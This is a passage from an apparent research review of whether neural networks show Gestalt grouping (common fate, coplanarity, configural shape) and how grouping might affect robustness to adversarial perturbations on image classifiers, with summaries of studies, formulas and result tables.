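The flow models seem to fail before any grouping. If the estimated motion of the object is mostly noise, no grouping rule can recover its outline. The segmentation network also learned how to use the motion it received by training on correct outlines. The study is therefore better evidence about which motion signals can support common fate than about whether networks learn to use the principle without such training.

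Tangemann and colleagues built the motion-energy model as a convolutional network, so as a control they could also train its layers from scratch. The retrained version scored 0.593 on the original videos and 0.027 on the dots. The architecture allowed a solution that ordinary training didn't produce, as with contour integration in AlexNet.

### Do the dots form one object?

Finding a moving region is easier than working out which parts belong together. Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *GenMatter*, tested the harder problem by marking one dot red and another green and asking 150 people whether both were on the same object. They compared the answers with a statistical model that groups small patches of matter into clusters, each moving roughly as a rigid body. The expected velocity of patch $\ell$ in cluster $k$ is

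$$\bar{v}_\ell = t_k + (R_k - I)(\mu_\ell - \mu_k),$$

where $t_k$ is the cluster's shift, $R_k$ its rotation, $I$ the identity matrix, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_k$ the centres of the patch and the cluster. This makes common fate more general than "moves in the same direction". The top and bottom of a turning wheel move in opposite directions, but a single rotation accounts for both.

Across 27 displays, the model's accuracy tracked people's closely ($r^2 = 0.86$), and the model made some of the same mistakes. In one display with slow sliding motion, 84% of people and 88% of the model's runs wrongly put the two dots on the same object. Without the clusters, $r^2$ fell to 0.41 or lower.

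FlowSAM, a trained network that segments video from optical flow, had an $r^2$ of only 0.04. But it can use motion in other conditions. On videos of textured objects rotating in front of a matching texture, it labelled 87% of pixels correctly, against 94% for GenMatter. FlowSAM's difficulty was with sparse dots, which fits what Tangemann and colleagues found. GenMatter's success supports the view that people group dots into units, but its designers built in the clusters, so its success doesn't show that a network would learn them.

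### Recognising actions from motion alone

Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, tested whether motion alone is enough to name an action. Twenty-two people learned five action categories, such as push-ups and lunges, from ordinary videos. They then saw versions in which moving noise replaced the picture. In the dense-noise version, a still background stays still, so the body can stand out as the moving region. In the random-dot version, dots appear and disappear throughout the frame, which makes the moving body much harder to pick out.

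The networks also trained only on ordinary videos. Guessing would score 20%.

| Observer | Ordinary videos | Dense noise | Random dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 84% | 79% |
| Two-stream network with coherence gate | 95% | 68% | 64% |
| Same network without the gate | 96% | 61% | 33% |
| Two-stream network with motion energy | 95% | 67% | 24% |
| I3D | 95% | 34% | 23% |
| MViTv2 | 100% | 27% | 21% |

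MViTv2, a video transformer, made no errors on ordinary videos but was almost at chance on the dots. It evidently recognises these actions by how the frames look.

The first network in the table has one stream for appearance and another for motion. Its *coherence gate*, which Kumar and Giese modelled on common fate, checks whether neighbouring pixels move in the same direction. If $n(y)$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of motion at pixel $y$, the coherence at pixel $x$ is the length of the average arrow in the 9-by-9 neighbourhood $N(x)$:

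$$c(x) = \Big\| \tfrac{1}{81} \sum_{y \in N(x)} n(y) \Big\|$$

$c$ is 1 if all 81 arrows point the same way and averages about 0.1 if their directions are random and unrelated. The network discards motion where $c$ is below 0.3 and weakens it where the arrows only partly align.

Adding the gate nearly doubled accuracy on random dots with the rest of the network unchanged. Few experiments isolate a grouping-like step this cleanly. But the gate works much like a noise filter. It captures common fate among neighbouring pixels without linking body parts that move differently, such as an arm and a leg swinging in opposite directions.

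The motion-energy result is surprising given Tangemann and colleagues' success, especially since both studies used 500 dots that lasted eight frames. But the tasks differed: Tangemann and colleagues had the model outline a single object from dots that followed the object's true motion, while Kumar and Giese had it name the action of a flexible body from dots that followed an estimate of the motion. Motion energy evidently helps with some of these problems but isn't a general solution.

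Recordings from monkeys suggest a similar gap. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared networks with activity at 131 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object processing. Networks trained on video predicted the later part of the response modestly better than image networks. According to Kumar and Giese's summary, the monkeys' neural responses generalised to videos without appearance cues, while the networks' generalisation was limited.

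### Models that watch video and answer in words

Larger models have not done better so far. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, made 451 videos of moving noise. In the videos that show words and objects, the noise inside the shape moves one way and the noise outside it moves the opposite way. Six people identified 98% of the contents. Every video-language model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

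The researchers then used a standard optical-flow method to find the boundaries between the two motions and drew these boundaries onto the frames. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 59%, so it could recognise many of the shapes once another program had turned the motion into visible edges.

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architectures cannot extract this information, partly because two models still scored 0% after fine-tuning. That conclusion is too strong, because the fine-tuning used only 400 videos, and a network may fail to learn from 400 examples what it could learn from millions.

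*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and a multiple-choice format. Each three-second video showed a word-like string, a rotating object or a human action made of dots, with six possible answers. People were right 99.6% of the time. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 17% and 21% when they received frames directly, compared with 17% for guessing.

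With the background dots removed, nine of the ten models read every string correctly, so their difficulty was in separating the strings from the background. Even without the background, the best model scored only 33% on actions, compared with 100% for people, so recognising a body from a few moving points is a further problem.

However, the models received 10 frames per second, while people saw 30. This could matter a lot, because in Upadhyay and colleagues' study people's accuracy on words fell from 96% at 30 frames per second to 36% at 10. Missing frames can't explain the whole gap between people and models, since GPT-4o still scored 0% at 30. But the size of the gap in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' study is uncertain, and the gap may not hold for later models. A model that can run code could also calculate the motion boundaries, which would solve the task without any grouping in its visual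 network.

### Gilchrist's two rooms

In Gilchrist's 1977 experiment on coplanarity, observers looked through a pinhole, which removed depth cues from binocular vision and head movement. They saw a dimly lit room with a doorway into a brightly lit one. A white paper attached to the doorframe appeared to be in the near room, next to a black paper, and looked white. Gilchrist then cut away its corners so that nearby surfaces seemed to overlap it. The paper now appeared to lie on the far wall and looked almost black, although the light from it had barely changed.

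Gilchrist's explanation became the *coplanar ratio principle*, which Radonjić and Gilchrist (2013), in *Depth effect on lightness revisited*, state precisely. It applies when the brightest part of the image gives off more than 30 times as much light as the darkest, which is about the difference between white and black surfaces under the same lamp. In that case, how light a surface looks depends on the ratio

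$$\frac{L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{coplanar neighbour}}},$$

where $L$ is the amount of light coming from each surface. Suppose the target gives off 30 units, the black paper 1 and the far wall 900. Compared with the black paper, the target is 30 times brighter and should look white. Compared with the wall, it is 30 times darker and should look black.

This version requires the two surfaces to be adjacent. According to *Depth inversion with a 3D structure influences brightness perception*, Lajos Kardos found only a small effect of depth when surfaces were not adjacent, but Radonjić, Dejan Todorović and Gilchrist later found a large one. The later result makes it more reasonable to call coplanarity a grouping principle, since surfaces seem to be compared because they share a plane, even when they don't touch.

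### Three-dimensional shape in networks

To group surfaces by plane, a network must represent something about their arrangement in depth. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, using line drawings of solids. People notice a change to such a drawing more easily when it alters the solid's three-dimensional shape than when an equivalent change affects only a flat pattern. To test networks for the same effect, the researchers compared distances between activations, much as Biscione and Bowers did with dots. Networks trained to recognise objects did not show the effect, and they also lacked the human patterns for occlusion and for separating a surface from its markings.

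Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, extended the tests to 32 networks and 15 properties. Three-dimensional processing was almost always absent. In a comparison of training sets, it appeared only in some networks trained on scenes or faces, not in those trained on ImageNet objects. Training on scenes may reward a network for representing layout, but it is less clear why training on faces would help.

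Even the positive results are uncertain, because Rajesh and colleagues counted a property as present whenever its score was above zero, however small. The negative results are uncertain too, because the main comparison used only the layer before the output. A network could represent depth in its middle layers and lose it by that layer.

*CueClash* (2026) concludes that when frontier vision-language models judge three-dimensional relations, their answers stay close to the flat layout of the image. This suggests that a model can reach a correct label without a good representation of depth.

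### What a probe for planes can show

A probe might still find information about depth in a network's activations. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) proposes questions for such a probe about two regions of a photograph, such as whether they lie on the same plane, whether their planes are perpendicular, or which is further away.

The same-plane question comes close to coplanarity, but a correct answer would not show that the network groups by plane. A plane is the set of points $p$ satisfying $n \cdot p = d$, where $n$ is the direction the surface faces and $d$ is the plane's distance from the camera along that direction. Suppose the features for region A encode $n_A$ and $d_A$, and those for region B encode $n_B$ and $d_B$. The probe can then answer correctly by checking whether the two pairs match, although the network itself may never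 have compared them.

The probe might not need geometry. Two patches of floor in a photograph usually lie on the same plane, so features that identify floor would often be enough. Surface orientation has the same problem, because a network could encode each patch's slant from its texture without relating one patch to another.

Gilchrist's design suggests a more direct test. Researchers could render two images in which the target and its surroundings have the same pixel values, except for small notches that make the target appear to lie in the far plane instead of the near one. They would train a readout on ordinary scenes to estimate surface lightness, then check whether its estimate for the target falls when it seems to lie on the bright wall. A third image, with notches of the same size that don't suggest overlap, would control for the change in outline. Weakening the network's connections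 between the target and its coplanar neighbours should reduce the effect more than weakening its connections to equally close surfaces in the other plane.

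## Whether classification depends on how parts are arranged

A network may represent a whole object and still name it from local pieces. The last layer's weights may draw only on units that each respond to one small part of the picture. In the extreme case, the score for label $c$ is an average over $N$ small patches:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot h(p_i)$$

Here $h(p_i)$ is the list of numbers that the network computes from patch $p_i$ alone, and $w_c$ holds the weights for the label. The positions of the patches don't appear in the formula, so rearranging them doesn't change the score.

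Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks like this, called BagNets. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that with patches 33 pixels wide, the right label was among a BagNet's five highest scores for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 9-pixel patches, the figure was still 70.0%. Predicting ImageNet labels therefore requires very little information about arrangement. Ordinary networks might use it anyway, which can be tested by rearranging an image's pieces and seeing whether the network's label changes.

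### Shape against texture

The best-known experiment on this subject did something different. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

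$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) extends the method to 120,000 images of rendered objects, with shading and internal contours, and still finds networks more biased towards texture than people are.

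A high shape bias doesn't show that a network is sensitive to how parts are arranged, partly because the measure is a ratio, the number of shape answers divided by the total of shape and texture answers. Suppose a network names the shape in 10 of 100 images and the texture in 40, for a shape bias of 20%. If new training cuts the texture answers to 5 without changing the 10 shape answers, the bias rises to 67%, although the network recognises no more shapes.

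In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) erased the conflicting texture from the background and kept it inside the object's outline. The shape stayed the same, yet shape bias rose substantially across their 86 models, by about as much as it rises with stylised training.

The other reason is that shape can be local. Geirhos and colleagues found that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached 48.9% top-five accuracy on stylised images, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. A good deal of what a network needs for these images evidently fits into a patch one-seventh as wide as the picture. The researchers nonetheless argued that stylised images force a network to integrate information over long distances, because a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0%.

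Texture may also matter less in ordinary photographs than in the conflict images, which contain an unusual amount of it. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) therefore studied real photographs in *Err on the Side of Texture*. They recorded a classifier's label scores for pictures of pure texture, then assigned each photograph the texture whose typical scores best matched the photograph's own. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs that had the usual texture for their class and photographs that didn't. Over 90% of the "natural adversarial examples" they examined, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently get wrong, had a texture other than the usual one for their true class.

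That last figure is close to circular. If a classifier mislabels a photograph as a honeycomb, its scores will resemble those for honeycomb-like textures, whatever caused the error. The assigned textures aren't arbitrary, since people picked the same one from four options 61% of the time. But the method can't distinguish errors caused by texture from errors with other causes.

### Rearranged silhouettes

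Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested local and global shape separately. They began with 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first choice was the shape's label for 5 silhouettes and the texture's label for 4, so neither cue worked well. The shape's label received an average probability of 17.9% for manufactured objects and 1.75% for animals. Baker and colleagues suspected that manufactured objects have more distinctive local parts. The claw of a hammer, for example, is a few short edges at particular angles, and a network can detect it without using the handle's position.

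To test whether classification depends on how parts are arranged, one experiment used six plain black silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly. One version of the silhouettes rearranged the parts but kept most of the local edges. Another kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in its top five | People, after one second |
|---|---|---|
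| Unaltered | 6 of 6 | 97% (other objects) |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth outline | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The contrast is striking, but it comes from only six images, one network and ten people for each version. The comparison also favours the network in one respect, because people had to write down a single answer and VGG-19 got five. Arrangement did have some effect on VGG-19, since the average probability of the right label was 2.26 times higher for the unaltered silhouettes than for the rearranged ones. The sawtooth result is harder to interpret. Several of the network's answers were curly-haired dogs, so the teeth probably acted as evidence for fur, and they may have outweighed information about overall shape that the network did have.

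*Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that networks trained on photographs matched human judgements of shape on several benchmarks. Local features could also explain this result. A network could match those judgements by encoding short stretches of outline accurately, without encoding how the stretches fit together.

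Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. Each half of these "Frankenstein" animals kept its outline, but the two no longer fitted together as one body. People found the altered animals harder to recognise, but the change made little difference to the networks. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), more brain-like training and architectures did not help, and no network accurately predicted people's answers on individual trials. Elder speculated that networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

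Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this design. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape doesn't change it, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences in how the parts are arranged.

### Grouping patterns in masked autoencoders

The networks in these early tests mostly learned from labels. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* reports different behaviour in masked autoencoders, the usual networks for masked-image training. The researchers first looked at activations, the lists of numbers that an attention head outputs for each position in the image. They reduced each list to its three principal components, the combinations of numbers that vary most, and displayed these as red, green and blue, so that positions with similar activations had similar colours.

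When the Kanizsa disks faced inwards, the blank interior of the triangle took on a different colour from the blank area outside it, but no triangle appeared when the disks were misaligned. The gaps in a dotted curve had nearly the same colour as the dots. When small squares formed separate clusters, each cluster had its own colour.

For convexity, the researchers used only the first component, whose sign separates figure from ground in photographs. Where a convex region met a concave one, the convex region got the sign for figure. This fits BEiT's tendency, described earlier, to fill in the notch of a dart. Adding a margin around the picture left this assignment unchanged in two examples and reversed it in a third, which the researchers consider consistent with human perception.

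These pictures are suggestive, but they come from selected heads and a handful of drawings. In the proximity result, two neighbouring squares may have similar activations merely because their position codes are similar. Keeping those two squares fixed and moving the others would help to distinguish this from grouping. The Kanizsa result doesn't have this problem, because the disks stay in the same places when they turn.

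### Finding the unscrambled photograph

The researchers suspected that grouping requires a network to register relations between distant parts of an image, so they measured this ability with an odd-one-out test. Each trial contains a photograph and two scrambled versions of it. Wen, Li and colleagues had published an earlier version of the test, with the same human data, in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023).

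The scrambling uses texture synthesis. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the new image matches the photograph on a set of statistics from a VGG network. For two channels $a$ and $b$ in a layer, the statistic is

$$G_{ab} = \sum_{x} A_a(x)\,A_b(x),$$

where $A_a(x)$ is the activation of channel $a$ at position $x$. It records how strongly the two channels respond at the same places, but the sum discards where those places are. A scrambled owl therefore has the same feathers and eyes, scattered across the image.

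The test compares the network's final activations for the three images by cosine similarity and picks as the odd one out the image least similar to the other two on average. It therefore picks the photograph only if the scrambled versions are more similar to each other than either is to the photograph. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Thirty-two people completed 16,800 trials, with instructions only to find the image that differed from the other two. They saw the three images for 0.8 seconds, had another 1.2 seconds to answer, and received no feedback. After every ten trials came a catch trial with a photograph, its mirror image and one scrambled image. The scrambled image was the right answer, which discouraged people from just looking for the real photograph. They answered 85.5% of the ordinary trials correctly.

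| Observer | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50 | labels, stylised images only | 52.6% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | labels | 54.8% |
| ViT-B | DINO | 74.9% |
| ViT-B | masked-image | 93.7% |

The stylised ResNet-50 had the highest shape bias of the networks Wen and colleagues tested, yet it scored well below the ordinary ResNet-50. Some of that gap may be due to the lack of normal photographs in its training, because a ResNet-50 trained on both normal and stylised images scored 73.3%, although the stylised images added little.

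Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with 2,000 labels instead of 1,000, adding one for the scrambled version of each class. Its score rose to 98.6%, as expected after training on this distinction, but its accuracy on stylised images hardly changed, going from 26.1% to 24.9%. Training can therefore change a network's sensitivity to layout with little effect on its resistance to altered textures.

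*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* extended the test to newer networks. Masked-image and image-text training gave much better scores than training with labels, and some of the networks did better than people. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, also improved greatly with masked-image training, so the gain doesn't depend on self-attention. DINOv2 was well behind both groups, even though it was trained on 142 million images.

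Fine-tuning these networks to classify ImageNet photographs lowered their scores, however they were first trained. In the image-text network that the researchers examined layer by layer, the drop occurred in the last few layers. Wen and colleagues had found a related pattern when they trained a small network to predict a patch's position from its activations. Position became harder to predict in the later layers of a supervised transformer but stayed easy to predict in a masked autoencoder. Filling in missing patches requires information about where things are, which a network can discard if it only has to classify the object.

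The researchers could largely reverse the loss by keeping only the strongest activations, roughly the top 20% to 30% in each channel of certain layers, and setting the rest to zero. A ConvNeXt trained on masked images and then fine-tuned for classification rose from 69.8 to 94.6. An older ConvNeXt, trained only with labels, rose from 62.1 to 88.1.

### What the odd-one-out score measures

Some of these scores are suspiciously high. In supervised transformers, attention heads in fairly early layers scored almost 100%, and the scores fell in later layers. The researchers conclude that these networks detect global structure early and then lose it. Alternatively, texture synthesis may leave small traces that both scrambled images share and the photograph lacks. An early layer could detect these traces without detecting the layout, and so could a masked autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct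 pixels. Making all three images synthetic would remove this cue.

The score also doesn't directly measure labels, since it compares activations. It can be evidence that a network is sensitive to arrangement, but not that the network uses arrangement to classify images. Even when keeping the strongest activations raises the score by 25 points, the network's labels might still depend on the same local pieces as before.

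The researchers describe the link to grouping as correlational. Masked autoencoders produce the Gestalt-like patterns and also do well on the test, but the experiments don't show that one ability depends on the other. It would help to know whether keeping only the strongest activations also restores a fine-tuned network's response to Kanizsa disks.

### The same pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues devised a test that does depend on the label. A *visual anagram* is a picture cut into 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. The researchers generated these pictures with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model estimated the noise in both arrangements. The researchers then returned the second estimate to the original order and combined it with the first,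 so the picture developed towards both animals at once.

The set contains 72 pairs drawn from nine animals. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly:

$$CSS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their correct labels. CSS stands for *configural shape score*. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly. A classifier that ignored arrangement would give both pictures the same label, so it could label half of the pictures correctly and still score zero. Random guessing would score 1 in 81, or about 1.2%.

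| Network | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | image-text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | image-text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | label-free | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | labels | 5.5% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | labels | 2.8% |

The best of the 86 models, which were DINOv2 transformers and image-text transformers, came close to human performance when people saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. The SigLIP and supervised transformers in the table have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), so general ability with photographs doesn't explain the difference between them.

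A high score is good evidence that arrangement affects the label. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may be unable to recognise either picture. The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, a style that is rare in ImageNet but must be familiar to a network trained on images from across the web. Measuring accuracy on single pictures in the same style, made without the anagram constraint, would show how much the style affects the score.

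New local features also appear where the pieces meet, and a network might recognise the animal from those. The BagNets' scores are evidence against this for features up to 33 pixels wide. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network could still rely on a medium-sized feature, such as an eye in one piece next to an ear in another. Such a network would be sensitive to arrangement, but not to the arrangement of the whole animal.

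### Cutting long-range connections

To find which layers use the arrangement of parts, Doshi and colleagues altered DINOv2's self-attention in selected layers. When they let each patch receive information only from patches at most one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply if the change was made in the middle layers. When they let each patch receive information only from patches further away, the score barely changed. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches than DINOv2 did.

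The first condition cuts about 95% of the connections and the second only about 5%, because only 13 of DINOv2's 256 image patches lie within two steps of a patch away from the edge, counting the patch itself. Cutting the same number of connections at random would make a fairer comparison. Still, a piece of the anagram is between four and five patches wide, so a network limited to two steps can hardly relate one piece to another in that layer. The fall in the score is what one would expect if the middle layers relate the pieces to one another.

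A comparison of activations points to the same stage. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a model's activations were for pictures that share all their pieces but show different animals, and for pictures that show the same animal in different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, shared pieces made activations more similar. Showing the same animal began to increase similarity just past the midpoint, and by the last layers shared pieces had no effect. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the larger effect in every layer.

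These experiments support *use*, which the earlier grouping tests mostly left open. They don't establish that the network treats the pieces as *one unit*. A network could learn that a trunk-like piece usually appears below an ear-like one, and add up many such relations, without encoding which pieces belong together. The anagrams also don't isolate any single Gestalt principle, because moving the pieces changes nearness, alignment and closure at once.

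### Shape bias without better anagrams

Across the models, the anagram score and shape bias were moderately correlated (0.64). But three methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on the anagram score. These included stylised training and keeping only the strongest activations, the latter of which had raised the odd-one-out score so much. The two studies used different networks, but the simplest explanation is that making activations more distinct doesn't make the label depend on layout.

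The anagram score correlated more strongly with accuracy on noisy photographs (0.81) than shape bias did (0.62). But the noise was random rather than adversarial, and the top-scoring models also had the most training data.

The third method was adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that already contain adversarial perturbations. Larger training perturbations produced a higher shape bias, which some comparisons also link to robust accuracy, but the anagram score stayed the same. Adversarial training can therefore make a network rely less on texture without making its labels depend more on how the parts are arranged.

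## How grouping could lower or raise adversarial vulnerability

The results for adversarial training suggest that a network can become more robust without grouping better. They leave open whether better grouping would make a network more robust, and there are plausible arguments that it would help, hurt, or make no difference.

### Smooth contours and ragged perturbations

Khan, Wong and Tripp argue in *Guarding Against Adversarial Attacks using Biologically Inspired Contour Integration* that grouping protects against adversarial attacks, as part of their case for adding a contour-integration layer to AlexNet. They reason that natural contours are mostly smooth, while perturbations often have quite different statistics. A network that favours aligned edges should therefore give a perturbation less weight than the object. For the argument to hold, the label must also depend on those edges.

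Natural contours are mostly smooth, as the image statistics described earlier suggest. Shadows, folds in cloth and the edge of a table are also smooth, so a network that favours smooth contours will favour these along with the object's outline.

Assuming that perturbations are ragged is much less safe, because an attacker computes the perturbation from the network's own gradient, so its form can change when the network does. Research on spatial frequency illustrates this (low frequencies are slow changes of brightness across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail). *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that the frequencies of perturbations depend on the dataset, contrary to many researchers' assumption that they must be high because people don't notice perturbations. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*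 (2023) adds that they also depend on which frequencies the network favours. By the same logic, attacks on a network that favours aligned edges may produce perturbations made of aligned edges.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked the leading defences from a 2017 competition using only low frequencies, for example the lowest 18% of the components. The defended networks were about as vulnerable as undefended ones. The winning entry had put a trained denoiser in front of an adversarially trained network, and the denoiser added no protection. The result shows the danger of a defence that depends on what perturbations usually look like. It doesn't directly refute the contour argument, because these perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255 and a slow change of brightness isn't a smooth contour.

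A perturbation can also be a smooth contour. In *Adversarial Scratches* (2022), Giulivi, Jere and colleagues drew coloured scratches on images along Bézier curves, smooth curves defined by a few points. In the most effective version, two points fix the ends of the scratch and a third controls its bend. A search program adjusted the points and the colour using only the network's outputs. A single scratch of about 50 pixels could fool an ImageNet classifier, and scratches also fooled a commercial captioning service from Microsoft. Grouping by good continuation would strengthen a scratch like this. People can see the scratch and still name the object, presumably because they group the two separately, which takes more than a preference for smooth lines.

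Khan and colleagues' layer strengthens aligned edges but leaves edges without aligned neighbours unchanged rather than weakening them. It also strengthens any perturbation that falls on a contour, along with the contour itself.

### Units that pull each other back

A newer version of the argument doesn't depend on smooth contours. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built networks from units that behave like oscillators and bind together by synchronising. In the basic model, unit $i$ has a phase $\theta_i$, its position in a repeating cycle, which changes at the rate

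$$\dot{\theta}_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i).$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the unit's own speed and $J_{ij}$ is the strength of its link to unit $j$. A positive link draws two units towards the same phase.

Suppose five units have the same speed and phase, and every link has strength 1. If a perturbation moves one unit ahead by 0.5 radians, the other four pull it back at a rate of 4 × sin(0.5), or 1.92. Each of those four moves forward at only 0.48, so the group mostly corrects the error. But if the perturbation moves all five units by 0.5, the differences between them are still zero and nothing pulls them back. Coupling therefore protects against isolated errors better than coordinated ones, and an attacker who can change every pixel can try to coordinate the errors.

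The best evidence for this version comes from Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They tested oscillator networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with attacks of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 64.98% with oscillators alone and 76.63% when the network first learned to predict one altered view of an image from another. An ordinary ResNet with the same pretraining had almost no robustness. None of these networks used adversarial training. Because the oscillators start in random states, the attack averaged its gradients over 20 runs.

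It is less clear that grouping causes the robustness. Increasing each oscillator from two dimensions to four improved accuracy on clean images but sharply reduced robust accuracy. If grouping is the cause, it should also have weakened with four dimensions, and measuring grouping in both versions would test this.

Such defences also call for caution because, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), every empirical defence of this sort except adversarial training has eventually been broken. The defence examined in that paper had a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10, including under AutoAttack, but the re-evaluation found it to be lower. Habibi and colleagues used black-box and transfer attacks to look for gradient masking, but an attack designed to disrupt the synchronisation itself would be a harder test.

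### Attacks through the context

The same dependence on neighbours could also make a network more vulnerable. In a network that groups, the response to one part of an image depends on other parts, so an attacker can affect each part both directly and through its context. A smaller change should therefore be enough to alter the network's output.

For ordinary networks, the doubtful step in this argument is the claim that context matters early in processing. In *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Biscione and Bowers report that grouping effects were negligible or reversed in every layer before the output. An attacker would have nothing to use where the effect is negligible, but could exploit a reversed effect because it still depends on context.

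Grouping also doesn't give the attacker a new ability to change the context, because the attacker could already change every pixel, and almost every pixel could already affect the label. Grouping can only make the response to those changes steeper, and only within limits. Khan and colleagues' layer multiplies a unit's own input by a signal from its neighbours, so changing the context can weaken a contour but can't create one where there is no input. A steeper response also doesn't necessarily make the label easier to change, as a small invented example shows.

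### Ten inputs and a threshold

Suppose a detector sums ten inputs, such as the outputs of edge filters. Four inputs lie on an object's contour and have the value 0.5, and the other six lie in the background and have the value 0. The detector reports the object if the sum exceeds 1, which is half the sum for the clean image. An attacker can change each input by up to $\epsilon$, even if that makes it negative.

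With equal weights, the clean total is 2 and the threshold is 1. Lowering each of the ten inputs by $\epsilon$ reduces the total to $2 - 10\epsilon$, which reaches the threshold at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The background adds nothing to the clean total but accounts for 60% of this reduction.

Now multiply the contour inputs by a fixed gain $g$. The clean total becomes $2g$, and the change needed is

$$\epsilon = \frac{2g/2}{4g+6} = \frac{g}{4g+6}.$$

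A threefold gain raises it to 0.167. No gain can raise it above 0.25, the value for a detector that ignores the background. Gain helps only by reducing the background's relative weight.

The background does limited harm with only ten inputs, but the potential harm grows with the number of inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that, for a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes that all shift the classifier's output in the same direction. For the 150,528 values of a standard image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388.

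A fixed gain requires the contour's location to be known in advance. A real grouping mechanism has to infer that location from the image, which the attacker is changing. Suppose the threefold gain applies only while every contour input is at least 0.4. Lowering one contour input by just over 0.1 then switches off the gain and reduces the total from 6 to about 1.9. This is below the threshold of 3, so the attacker now needs to change one input instead of ten.

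The switch does make it harder to create a false object. Starting from a blank image, the attacker has to raise every input by 0.3 to reach the threshold. But whatever threshold this detector uses, at least one of the two kinds of attack needs a change of no more than 0.1 per input.

Finally, take a detector that uses only the contour total $S$. Without any gain, it reports the object when $S > 1$. Now let the gain be $1 + S$, which is again threefold for the clean image, where $S = 2$. The score is $S(1+S)$, and lowering each contour input by 0.01 reduces it by about 0.20, compared with 0.12 under a fixed threefold gain. This is the extra leverage through context. But if the threshold moves from 1 to 2 to match, then for any $S$ above −2,

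$$S(1+S) > 2 \iff S > 1.$$

The decision boundary hasn't changed, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before.

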